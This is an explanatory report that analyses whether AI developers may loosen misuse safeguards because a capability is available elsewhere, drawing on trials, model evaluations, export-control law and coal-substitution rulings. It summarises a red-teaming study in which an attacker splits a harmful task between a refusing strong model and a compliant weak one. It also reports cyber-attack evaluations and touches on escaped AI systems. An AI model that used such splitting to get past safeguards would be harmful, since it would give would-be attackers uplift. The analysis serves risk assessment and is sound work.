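Pooling the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis not planned in advance, suggests that access to language models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a small handicap to a large benefit, with a modest benefit most likely.

The detailed results show which kinds of help the models supplied:

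| What the participant needed | What happened in the trial |
|---|---|
| Getting started | The model group made its first requests for materials sooner |
| Selecting materials | The two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates, and the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and reagents |
| Following a procedure | More of the model group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked |
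| Growing cells | 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the control group, a gap just short of statistical significance |
| Hands-on technique | Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model |

The rating for YouTube fits the idea that people learn tacit skill by watching. The researchers had expected beginners to find cell growth hard, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the control group managed it with the internet alone. This supports the claim that useful help was already online. It also weakens the common reassurance that the need for tacit skill will stop amateurs, whatever they can read.

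Beginners may also have been bad at getting help from the models. Two in five participants with access never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and the heaviest users did no better at growing cells than the rest. More experienced users might have gained more. The models dated from mid-2025, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks of the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst a leading model could do.

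The trial is still the best public evidence on beginners, and no comparable laboratory trial with a 2026 model appears to have been published as of October 2026. The trial received funding from the Frontier Model Forum, whose member companies have an interest in the result. However, the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main analysis in advance.

By contrast, Anthropic stated in its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for new chemical or biological weapons. This developer's assessment carries less weight than a randomised trial, but the two findings can both be true, because Mythos 5 is about a year newer and the assessment concerns different people. A well-resourced team already has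 trained staff and equipment, so better knowledge may be what it lacks. Hong and colleagues suggest something similar, writing that experts can recognise a model's mistakes and ask it sharper questions. A developer therefore can't use a trial on beginners to show that a safeguard against skilled teams is pointless.

The interval is wide, so someone has to choose which part of it to plan for. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise developers to set their thresholds with a margin of safety for uncertainty in the estimates. Here, that would mean planning for an effect closer to 2.6 than 1.4 where a successful attack could kill many people. For smaller harms, the middle of the range is a reasonable guide.

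### Availability in the models' own rules

Developers also write the test into the rules their models apply to individual requests. The January 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, lists eight considerations that affect how much weight Claude should give to a possible harm. One is how much difference Claude's answer would make, "e.g., if the request involves freely available information". Availability lowers the weight of a harm, but Claude should also consider other factors, including how severe the harm would be and how many people it would affect.

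Anthropic illustrates the argument's limits by imagining that 1,000 people ask which common household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most are curious or want to stay safe, the answer is easy to find, and a person with bad intentions would gain little from it. So Claude can probably explain which products not to mix, and why. But if someone asks for step-by-step instructions for making such gases at home, Claude should be more hesitant, "even if the user could get this information elsewhere".

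Anthropic's stated reason is that giving the instructions without hesitation would be out of character for Claude. The instructions also provide more uplift than the name of a dangerous mixture, which is a single fact, because someone searching for a working procedure would have to select and assemble the information and might get it wrong. For the gravest harms, availability hardly counts. Claude must refuse to help create biological weapons regardless of instructions from users or business customers, and Anthropic writes that some tasks are so risky that Claude should decline even if only one asker in a million could use the answer to hurt others.

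OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its "formal framework for model behavior". The first version, from May 2024, gave availability a more prominent place. According to a news report headed *Openai model spec behavior rules guidelines artificial intelligence*, it barred instructions for creating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. But by default the assistant was to provide information if it had other reasonable uses "or if the information is generally easy to find online". The example was a question about Select Agents, the pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates most tightly. The rule works well for questions like that. Taken literally, though, the word "or" makes being easy to find a sufficient reason to provide information, even when it has no reasonable use except harm.

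OpenAI later reorganised these rules. Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, summarises a version that classes information hazards as "restricted content", which the model may transform but not otherwise produce. It might, for example, translate a hazardous text that the user pastes in. This exception makes sense when the user already has everything of value in the text, but less sense when the user supplies forty scattered papers and asks for one procedure, since Morland did the same kind of work. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* also says the model should never give detailed instructions for building a bomb. Such instructions have been on the internet for decades, so this rule evidently depends on how detailed and dangerous the answer is, regardless of who else has published it.

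### Which requests pass the test

An assessor who has no time for a full trial can run a rough one. The assessor asks someone with the misuser's likely level of skill to spend a day on the request, using a search engine with AI answers switched off, and then compares what that person finds with what the model gives when the safeguard is off. The argument succeeds if the searcher's findings are as correct and usable as the model's answer.

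| Request | What the searcher still lacks | Does the argument succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| A single fact, such as the boiling point of a solvent | Nothing | Yes |
| Textbook material, such as how viruses copy themselves | Perhaps a clearer explanation | Yes |
| A safety warning, such as which cleaning products not to mix | Nothing | Yes |
| A full procedure that is already on a public website | A way to tell whether it is correct | Only if the searcher can find it and recognise it as sound |
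| One procedure drawn from many scattered papers | Selection and assembly | No |
| The reason why the user's own experiment failed | Someone who can interpret the results | No |
| A method adapted to the equipment the user owns | Judgement about what can safely change | No |

A "no" in the last column means that the developer can't justify answering just by pointing to a search engine, and has to weigh the help to students against the help to an attacker. Answering may still be right, because a student whose cells have died needs the same diagnosis as a would-be attacker whose cells have died, and there are far more students.

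## Testing the claim that a rival or open model already offers it

Unlike a search engine, another language model can diagnose a failed experiment, so a rival's model could in principle supply all the help that a safeguard withholds. Whether it does has to be measured. Williams and colleagues say a developer would have to establish that the other model has the capability, that its safeguards are weaker, and that matching them wouldn't meaningfully raise the total risk. They add that no company's safety policy explains how the company does this. Anyone estimating how many misusers would switch must also first find out whether those people could get the other model and run it at a similar cost.

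### Does the other model have the capability?

The usual mistake is to rely on the other developer's own claims about its model. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and rated its coding ability roughly between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Three weeks later, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), in which the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written and kept private.

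CAISI's results, in percent, show how much depends on the choice of test:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing software bugs (public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Hacking puzzles (public) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
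| Building exploits for known flaws (public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 looks equal to Opus 4.8 on the science questions alone, but it is 19 points behind on the private software test. This is partly because the science test is now too easy to separate the models. Its training data may also have included public test questions and answers. An assessor can suspect this when a model's standing drops on tasks it can't have seen before.

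The test also has to measure the disputed capability. Z.ai published no cyber test results, so a developer who loosened a cyber safeguard because of the announcement would have been guessing at the model's cyber ability from a claim about coding.

The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It warns that tests can also overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host makes a model look worse than it is. CAISI guarded against this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores.

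Even a developer with full access to a model can be unsure what it can do. Williams and colleagues point out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while still determining whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A competitor has less evidence about the model and may want to find that it has the capability in question.

### Are its safeguards really weaker?

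A model that never refuses a tester's questions may still have safeguards, because its provider can also monitor accounts and ban users. The provider may keep quiet about these measures for security or commercial reasons. Williams and colleagues also note that two companies can reach the same level of protection with quite different training methods. An afternoon of test questions will miss most of this, and a tester who concludes that there are no safeguards may discover the mistake only if the provider closes their accounts.

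Whether a model refuses also depends on the kind of request. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests that CAISI gave it, but it never refused on 10 tasks that involved building exploits over many steps and stated no malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the US models did, but less often than other Chinese models. People could cite different results from this set to call GLM-5.2 careful or reckless, so a claim that a model has weaker safeguards should specify the kind of request.

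Refusals count for less in an open-weight model because users can remove them. The UK AI Security Institute found that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of recent open models. Leaving a dangerous capability out of a model before release may give longer-lasting protection, and an assessor would notice its absence when testing what the model can do.

A capability score also doesn't measure what the public can get. CAISI ran the tests in the table on versions of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview with the providers' system-level safeguards switched off. That is the right way to find out what a model can do, but ordinary customers of OpenAI or Anthropic don't get those versions. Companies could learn more by letting competitors test their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for each other in 2025.

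### Can the people concerned get it and run it?

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but running it is harder. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open models take substantial computing power and technical expertise to run and adapt, so the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced groups. Z.ai helped to write the framework and has an interest in that conclusion. The point about hardware is still sound, and CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips that few individuals own. A person without such chips can pay a hosting company to run the model, but the host may have its own rules and keep records.

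For people who can get access, open models are often cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a long simulated attack at about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' list prices, and DeepSeek V4-Pro also got less far. A fairer comparison covers only the tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, which cost $15.17 each with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2.

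The typical error is to compare prices per word of output instead of per finished job. In November 2026, the Israeli security firm A Security tested seven models on websites with planted vulnerabilities. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, each confirmed finding cost $0.81 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $10.49 with GLM-5.3, which was slightly more than with the cheapest closed model. These costs exclude several parts of a full scan.

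Reliability also varied. GLM-5.3 found every vulnerability at least once over three runs, but only 86% of them in a typical run. That may not matter to an attacker who can try repeatedly. The firm also had to change DeepSeek's hosting provider after trouble in earlier runs, so people using the same open model through different providers may not get the same service.

### How export-control law tests availability

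US exporters have long made a version of this argument. A company that can't get a licence to sell a sensitive machine abroad may complain that the customer will buy one from a foreign competitor instead. US regulations call this "foreign availability". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, tests for it under its *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. The procedure covers only national security controls, and parts of it are clearly out of date, since its list of controlled countries still includes Estonia.

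A claim must meet four criteria:

| Criterion | Meaning in the regulations | A counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Available in fact | The country makes the item or can get it from a third country | Misusers can actually use the capability |
| Non-US source | The supplier is outside US jurisdiction | The supplier is outside the developer's control |
| Sufficient quantity | There is enough of it to make the US control ineffective | Misusers can get enough access and computing power to defeat the purpose of the safeguard |
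| Comparable quality | It has the listed characteristics and is alike in function, technology, performance, service life and anything else that matters to the purpose of the control | The other model performs as well on the dangerous task |

The definition of quality is more useful than the general talk of "similar capabilities" common in AI. If the government controls a machine tool because of its precision, a foreign tool that is equally fast but less precise isn't comparable. Likewise, if a safeguard concerns exploits, another model with the same overall score isn't comparable if it is much worse at building them.

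The rule on availability also applies well to AI. For countries not on the controlled list, an item ordinarily doesn't count as available if buyers can get it only under a similar licence from a government that cooperates with the United States on controls. By analogy, a capability that a rival offers only to vetted customers isn't available to people who would fail the vetting.

An advertisement, a sales receipt or a shipping document can help to show BIS that an item is available. Evidence of quality can include a sample of the foreign item, records from its users and a comparison by an independent laboratory. BIS considers who supplied each piece of evidence, how reliable that source has been and whether other evidence supports or contradicts it. It usually wants several types of evidence for each criterion. By this standard, Z.ai's announcement, like an advertisement, shows that the model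 exists and is on offer but is little evidence of its quality.

The exporter can make the claim, but the Secretary of Commerce rules on it, normally within four months. BIS first gathers its own evidence, including from the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies.

Three further rules deal with problems that AI developers also face. An exporter can't use appeals against denied licences to defeat a control through a series of small sales that together amount to a sufficient quantity. BIS can review a finding when circumstances change and restore a control it had lifted. The President can keep a control in place for six months, and then for up to twelve more, even though the item is available abroad. During that time the government must negotiate with the source country to end the availability. If the talks fail, BIS lifts the control.

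The analogy is weaker in other places. A factory can make only so many machine tools, but people can copy model weights without limit, so for AI "sufficient quantity" depends mostly on computing power. For controlled countries, BIS can also estimate the needs of a known military, whereas an AI developer has to estimate the needs of many people whose identity and skill it doesn't know.

### How far open models trail

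Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models in months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) explains one way to measure it, which is to count back from the day an open model's weights came out to the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or better score. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November 2026, and its score matched one Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open model had come out by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

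Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single index. In May 2026, it found that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so the gap can sound larger or smaller depending on the unit. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a separate result for cyber tasks, from October 2026.

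| Source | Date | Type of task | Best open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall | Average of leading models | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall | Average of leading models | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Separate cyber skills | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
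| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |

AISI also tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was about five months behind on separate skills. In AISI's internal tests of open models from 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI's later figure of 6 to 7 months doesn't prove that the gap has widened again, because the two organisations use different tests. The newest overall figure also doesn't necessarily apply to cyber tasks, because Moonshot reportedly removed cyber functions from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

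Open models seem to come closest on short tasks and to fall behind on long ones. AISI's results show this pattern, though it tested fewer long simulations and treats them as weaker evidence. A November test by the evaluation company Vals also suggests this. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, relaying a WIRED report, says that an OpenAI model with restricted access met 81% of objectives and a DeepSeek model that anyone can download met 73%. In the harder scenario, where the model had to get from one company's network into another's, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21.

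A Security's test seems to contradict this, because both open models matched or beat all five closed ones. But the closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, not Anthropic, and the models worked through leads the firm had prepared. Open models may have caught up at that task without having caught up at carrying out a long attack on a network.

### What a few months are worth

Because of these gaps, whether a capability is "available elsewhere" depends on when the claim is made. When a developer restricts a new capability in April, it may be right that no open model has it, but that may no longer be true by October. People who want the restriction lifted sometimes argue that everyone will have the capability soon anyway. Lifting it early would give up the months of delay, which may be the restriction's whole benefit.

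In a hypothetical case, a company that makes hospital software needs four months to fix a set of flaws and get the fixes to its customers. Open models will be able to find the same flaws in six months. Restricting the developer's model for those six months gives the company enough time. If the developer lifts the restriction after two months, attackers can use the model for two months while the hospitals are still exposed.

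AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare, which helps only if they use it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of large US companies access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and write working exploits, under a programme called Project Glasswing. A social-media post reproduced by Mediafax summarises a study that compared 13 of these companies with 267 Chinese technology firms that couldn't join. It estimated that the 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws than they otherwise would have. The estimated gain fell to about 40% when they were compared with 26 large firms from outside China. Anthropic had picked the participants, and a count of disclosed flaws doesn't show how many attacks the work prevented.

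After a flaw is found, the repair still has to reach users. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet shipped. Restricting the strongest closed models does not protect users during that delay once an open model is good enough to write the exploits.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that such restrictions achieve much. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits an earlier post in which he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had come out as an open-weight model in April. In his view, GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level, and more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of serious harm. By 30 October, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that some people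 called "Black October", he largely stood by this argument but was nervous about it and no longer sure "fine" was the right word.

His evidence, a quiet month in September, can't show what would have happened in April. Defenders had no head start in April, but by the time GLM-5.3 came out, they had been using Mythos Preview for several months. AISI also cautions that the lag it measured doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

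### OpenAI's measurements for gpt-oss

OpenAI gave one of the most careful versions of the argument in August 2025, when it released its gpt-oss models with open weights. Because outsiders could retrain the models, OpenAI's researchers did so first. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to approximate what a determined misuser might achieve.

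The retrained versions of gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" risk threshold in both fields. Wallace and colleagues also compared them with open models, including DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and concluded that gpt-oss might add marginally to biological capabilities but didn't substantially advance what open models could do. OpenAI said the results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

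This is much better than pointing at a rival. The researchers named the other models, tested the capabilities in dispute and assumed that the safeguards would fail. The comparison with o3 gave them a second reason for the release, because it put the model below a threshold that didn't depend on other open models. Later figures for general ability are consistent with the conclusion. Epoch AI scores gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, at 140.8, below the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 (142.2) and the July 2025 version of Qwen3 (145.8), although the margins of error overlap.

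OpenAI reported that outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the study and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. Any study of this kind would still have some weaknesses. OpenAI was assessing its own release, and another team with more time might have got the model to perform better. The tests also left out laboratory work. "Marginally" still means a small increase in risk, and the release could not be undone.

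### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

A restricted model can lose its lead within weeks. AISI tests models on a simulated company network with about 20 machines and no active defenders. A full attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In May 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed the full attack in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April.

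Ten runs per model is a small sample. Even if the two models were equally good, a difference this large would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The results are also compatible with a large lead for Mythos Preview. In CAISI's wider tests, GPT-5.5 was ahead on hacking puzzles and well behind on building exploits, which suggests that the better model depends on the task. "Nearly matched" is a fair description of the models' results on the network attack, but not on exploit building.

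Anthropic limited who could use Mythos Preview, while OpenAI sold access to GPT-5.5 widely but with the system-level safeguards that CAISI had left out of its capability tests. How much help a would-be attacker could get from GPT-5.5 depended on how well those safeguards worked. Hugging Face's trouble with refusals in July shows that commercial guardrails blocked some requests, but not that they would stop a patient attacker.

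Neither of the obvious alternatives to Mythos Preview would have met the export-control criteria in July 2026. GPT-5.5 came close on quality, at least for some tasks, but was available only with safeguards. GLM-5.2 was available to anyone with the hardware, but it scored 21.4% on exploit building against 57.2% for Mythos Preview, and on AISI's network it stalled at around step 11 on average. Because no single model offered both GPT-5.5's ability and GLM-5.2's openness, the two models together do not show that the capability was already available.

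Nobody appears to have cited the network results as a reason to open up Mythos Preview. The nearest cases are Anthropic's June statement, which cited GPT-5.5 to oppose the recall of a different model, Fable 5, and Lambert's argument, which relied on GLM-5.3. OpenAI couldn't have used the match to justify loosening GPT-5.5 either, because hardly any of the misusers it turned away could have accessed Mythos Preview.

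## Estimating how much misuse would move elsewhere

An unprotected model elsewhere makes a safeguard pointless only if misusers switch to that model. Developers can rarely observe this switching, but they can estimate how much it matters by applying the earlier formula to a whole population of would-be misusers.

Suppose that *N* people try to misuse developer A's model. As before, *a*, *b* and *r* are the chances of success with A's model, with source B and with ordinary tools, and *d* is displacement. If A loosens its safeguard, *N* × *a* of them succeed. Subtracting the successes that would happen even if A refused gives the number that loosening adds:

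*N* × [*a* − *d* × *b* − (1 − *d*) × *r*].

The table uses invented numbers. There are 1,000 would-be misusers, of whom 1% would succeed with A's model and 0.2% with ordinary tools.

| Displacement | Chance of success with B | Successes if A refuses | Successes if A loosens | Added by loosening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 90% | 1% | 9.2 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1% | 6 | 10 | 4 |
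| 90% | 0.6% | 5.6 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 100% | 0.6% | 6 | 10 | 4 |

In the second row, 900 people go to B and 9 succeed, and the other 100 contribute 0.2 successes on average. If B were as good as A, showing that 90% of misusers would switch would nearly settle the matter. But if only 0.6% of people succeed with B, loosening adds 4.4 successes, which is more than it adds when half the misusers never switch to an equally good B. Even if every misuser would switch, loosening still adds successes when B is worse.

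A modest gap in capability can matter this much because it affects everyone who switches. Starting from the second row, cutting the chance of success with B by a tenth, to 0.9%, has about the same effect as cutting displacement from 90% to 80%. A ratio of six to ten is plausible. In CAISI's exploit-building test, GLM-5.2 scored a little over half as much as Opus 4.8, although a test score isn't the same as an attacker's chance of success.

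### People who would not otherwise have tried

The formula assumes that the same 1,000 people will try no matter what A does. But some people will try only because a helpful product is already open in front of them. A bored teenager might ask the chatbot he uses for homework how to break into a classmate's account, but wouldn't download and set up another model to find out.

Suppose there are 200 such people. If A loosens, they add 200 × 1% = 2 successes. If A refuses, they drop the idea, so displacement doesn't offset any of that increase. In the second row of the table, loosening would then add 2.8 successes instead of 0.8.

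Nobody seems to know how large this group is. It is probably larger for harms that take little effort, such as fake sexual images, than for weapons that take months of work. An assessor who counts only people with a settled plan will miss the whole group.

### Harms that do not move

Displacement doesn't apply to accidental harm, because people whom A protects from bad medical advice don't go looking for it at B. If A loosens a safeguard and exposes a million more people to advice that seriously injures 1 in 100,000 of them, ten more people get hurt, whatever B's product does. The exception is users who switch to A from B when B's safeguards are equally loose, because they were already exposed to the same risk.

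The same is true of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer can't stop it. Williams and colleagues point out that if one model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, two such models could double the probability. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one event is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. The figure would be lower if both models tended to fail in the same circumstances. But Williams and colleagues also warn that escaped systems might amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code, which could make the outcome worse than two separate events. A developer who cites a rival's poorly contained system as a reason to relax its own containment would add a second risk of roughly the same size.

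### What full displacement requires

For misuse, Williams and colleagues give reasons to doubt each of their three conditions for matching an equally capable rival's weaker safeguards.

Misusers may lack *awareness* of which models could help them, because information about a model's dangerous abilities isn't always public. Some will use the most famous model even if a more obscure one would help them more. If the famous model is A's, loosening its safeguards makes effective help available in the model they already use.

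Williams and colleagues think *low switching costs* are probably the rule. The exceptions include models that need a lot of computing power or are hard to build into other software, and people who already use A's model and would have to start again.

*No complementarities* means that having two unprotected models is no more useful than having one. Suppose that A and B each give a 1% chance of success and that displacement is complete. Under the formula, loosening A's safeguard then adds no successes. But if the models are good at different steps, someone who uses both might have a 1.3% chance, and loosening A's safeguard would raise the total from 10 successes to 13.

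*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) provides the evidence that combinations matter. It studies an attacker who has a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weak model that mostly doesn't. Many harmful tasks have a difficult part that looks harmless and an easy part that is plainly harmful. The attacker gives the difficult part to the strong model and the easy part to the weak one, so they never have to get past the strong model's safeguards.

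In one experiment, Jones and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use models to produce working code with a deliberate security flaw, across 300 combinations of programming problem and flaw. With Claude 3 Opus as the strong model and Llama 2 70B as the weak one, the attacker succeeded in 43% of cases. With either model alone, the attacker succeeded in no more than about 3%, even after splitting the task into parts and giving them all to the same model. No other pair showed as large a gain. Another weak model, Mixtral 8x7B, had a success rate of 25% alone and 31% with Opus. Success tended to rise as either model in the pair improved, so Jones and colleagues expect the problem to grow.

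The models tested are now old, and one language model wrote the problems and another graded the answers. But a jump from 3% to 43% is too large for a few grading mistakes to explain.

These experiments show that a misuser whom A refuses can still get A's help with the harmless parts and finish the job with B. An assessor should therefore measure *b* by letting testers use B together with the refusing version of A. That will often make *b* higher than B's score alone, and the refusal less valuable than it looked. The experiments don't show how much loosening the safeguards would have added, because the strong model never dropped them. But complementary strengths can also raise the chance of success after A loosens, as in the 1.3% example, so the assessor has to test the combination both with A's safeguards in place and with them loosened.

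### Do refused users switch?

No published study appears to have measured how many misusers switch to another AI product after a refusal. The available evidence is about people other than misusers, or about switching for reasons other than a refusal, and it is mixed.

Ordinary enthusiasts seem to move between products easily. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users of AI chat products in late 2025. Of 170 active users who gave complete answers, 82.4% had used at least two products in the past six months, and the paper describes the barriers to switching as negligible. The survey recruited mostly through online technology communities, so its sample contains many heavy users. Having a second app doesn't mean someone will repeat a refused request there, or that the second app will fulfill it.

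Software developers seem much less likely to move. *When the Model Retires* (2026) looked at what open-source projects did when an AI provider withdrew a model their software relied on. Of 2,236 changes that named a replacement, only 8% moved to a different provider. The share was no higher among projects that reported a breakage. This suggests that habit and convenience matter a lot even when people have to change something. But misusers have a stronger reason to leave, because a provider that retires a model usually offers an obvious successor, while one that refuses a harmful request offers nothing in its place.

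In a user study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that direct refusals drew more negative reactions than any other way of responding. Such reactions may lead some users to go elsewhere, but they don't measure how many do.

Reports on actual misusers provide more direct evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly finding threat actors who appeared to use several models. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), they typically planned with ChatGPT and carried out their schemes with other models. The operators of one group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to work on automated phishing that they wanted to run on DeepSeek. These people knew about other models and could use them, which supports the awareness and switching conditions for attackers of this kind. But they used the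 models together, which counts against the condition of no complementarities.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT refused to plan a covert influence operation against the Japanese prime minister for a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The wider campaign involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models, many of them Chinese, that the operators ran themselves.

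This is good evidence that a refusal won't stop a large state organisation. It is weaker evidence that another model replaced the missing help, because the staff may have written the plan themselves. Outsiders also can't tell whether the plan was as good as it would have been with the refused help. The case became known only because the user returned to the service that had refused him. Threat reports, like CrowdStrike's count of attacks with DeepSeek, leave out people who gave up, so they tend to make displacement look higher than it is.

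An assessor can reasonably put displacement close to 100% for a well-staffed government campaign, but any single figure for a lone amateur would be a guess. It is better to calculate separately for each kind of misuser and to try a wide range for amateurs, say 30% to 95%. If the case for loosening fails over most of that range, the developer needs better evidence before going ahead.

Developers could get some of that evidence by giving volunteers a harmless but fiddly task, having the assistant refuse to help a random half of them, and recording how many finish the task with another product. Volunteers aren't criminals, and the result would be rough, but it would measure what people do after a refusal.

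### How courts have treated "perfect substitution"

Without measurements, people can easily assume that all misuse would move elsewhere. Government agencies and mining companies have made the same assumption about coal, arguing that a new mine adds nothing to carbon dioxide emissions because customers would otherwise buy the same amount from another mine. Lawyers call this assumption "perfect substitution".

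The US Bureau of Land Management relied on this assumption when it approved four coal leases in Wyoming. The leases would extend the lives of two mines that together produced about a fifth of the country's coal. The Bureau concluded that refusing them would not appreciably change national emissions. Environmental groups sued, and the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the assumption in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017).

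The judges found nothing in the Bureau's records to show that other mines could easily replace 230 million tons a year, or do so at a similar price. The Bureau itself had written that the replacement coal would cost more, yet it assumed that power companwould burn just as much of it. A government forecast that the Bureau relied on for other points cast doubt on this assumption, because in a scenario where coal prices were 52% higher in 2030, Americans used 16% less coal. The court called the assumption "irrational" because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand.

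The ruling is notable because US courts generally defer to agencies in such cases. According to E&E News' *Feds on notice as court smacks down climate review for coal*, it was the first time an appeals court had directly addressed the theory for coal leasing. But the court didn't estimate how much coal other mines would supply, didn't require the Bureau to use a particular computer model, and left the leases in place. The Bureau could still choose the more harmful option if it gave a rational account of the effects.

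Two years later, Chief Judge Brian Preston of the New South Wales Land and Environment Court relied partly on this decision in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* (2019). A company wanted to mine 21 million tonnes of coal over 16 years. Its expert said that if Australian mines didn't meet the demand, investors would develop mines in countries such as India and Indonesia. Preston replied that those countries might follow Australia's example and refuse new mines too. He also held that nobody could assume substitution without evidence about supply, demand and prices.

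According to a commentary on the *Gloucester Resources case*, Preston rejected the mine mainly because of its effects on the landscape and local community, with climate change as a further reason. The commentary also lists eight earlier Australian cases in which governments or courts accepted some version of the substitution argument, so judges haven't been unanimous. Preston added that an unacceptable impact doesn't become acceptable because another project might cause the same one. That objection is about responsibility, and it would need an answer even if the company had produced better figures.

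Just as a higher price deters some coal buyers, the extra time, money and skill needed to use the next-best model will deter some misusers but not others. The coal comparison may understate displacement in AI, because coal, like machine tools, is in limited supply and open-weight models aren't. That is a reason to expect a high figure, but a developer still has to support it with evidence, as the Bureau should have done.

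### Time as the cost of switching

A developer can estimate displacement indirectly by asking how much time each route would take a misuser. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) presents a model along these lines. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. This one concerns a hypothetical AI assistant and novice misusers, who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

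The model starts from two estimates by experts. One is a curve, *p*(*t*), that gives the chance of success for someone who spends time *t* on the attempt. The other is the distribution *f*(*t*) of how much time people are willing to spend. If there are *k* attempts a year and each success does damage *D*, the yearly risk is

*R* = *k* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

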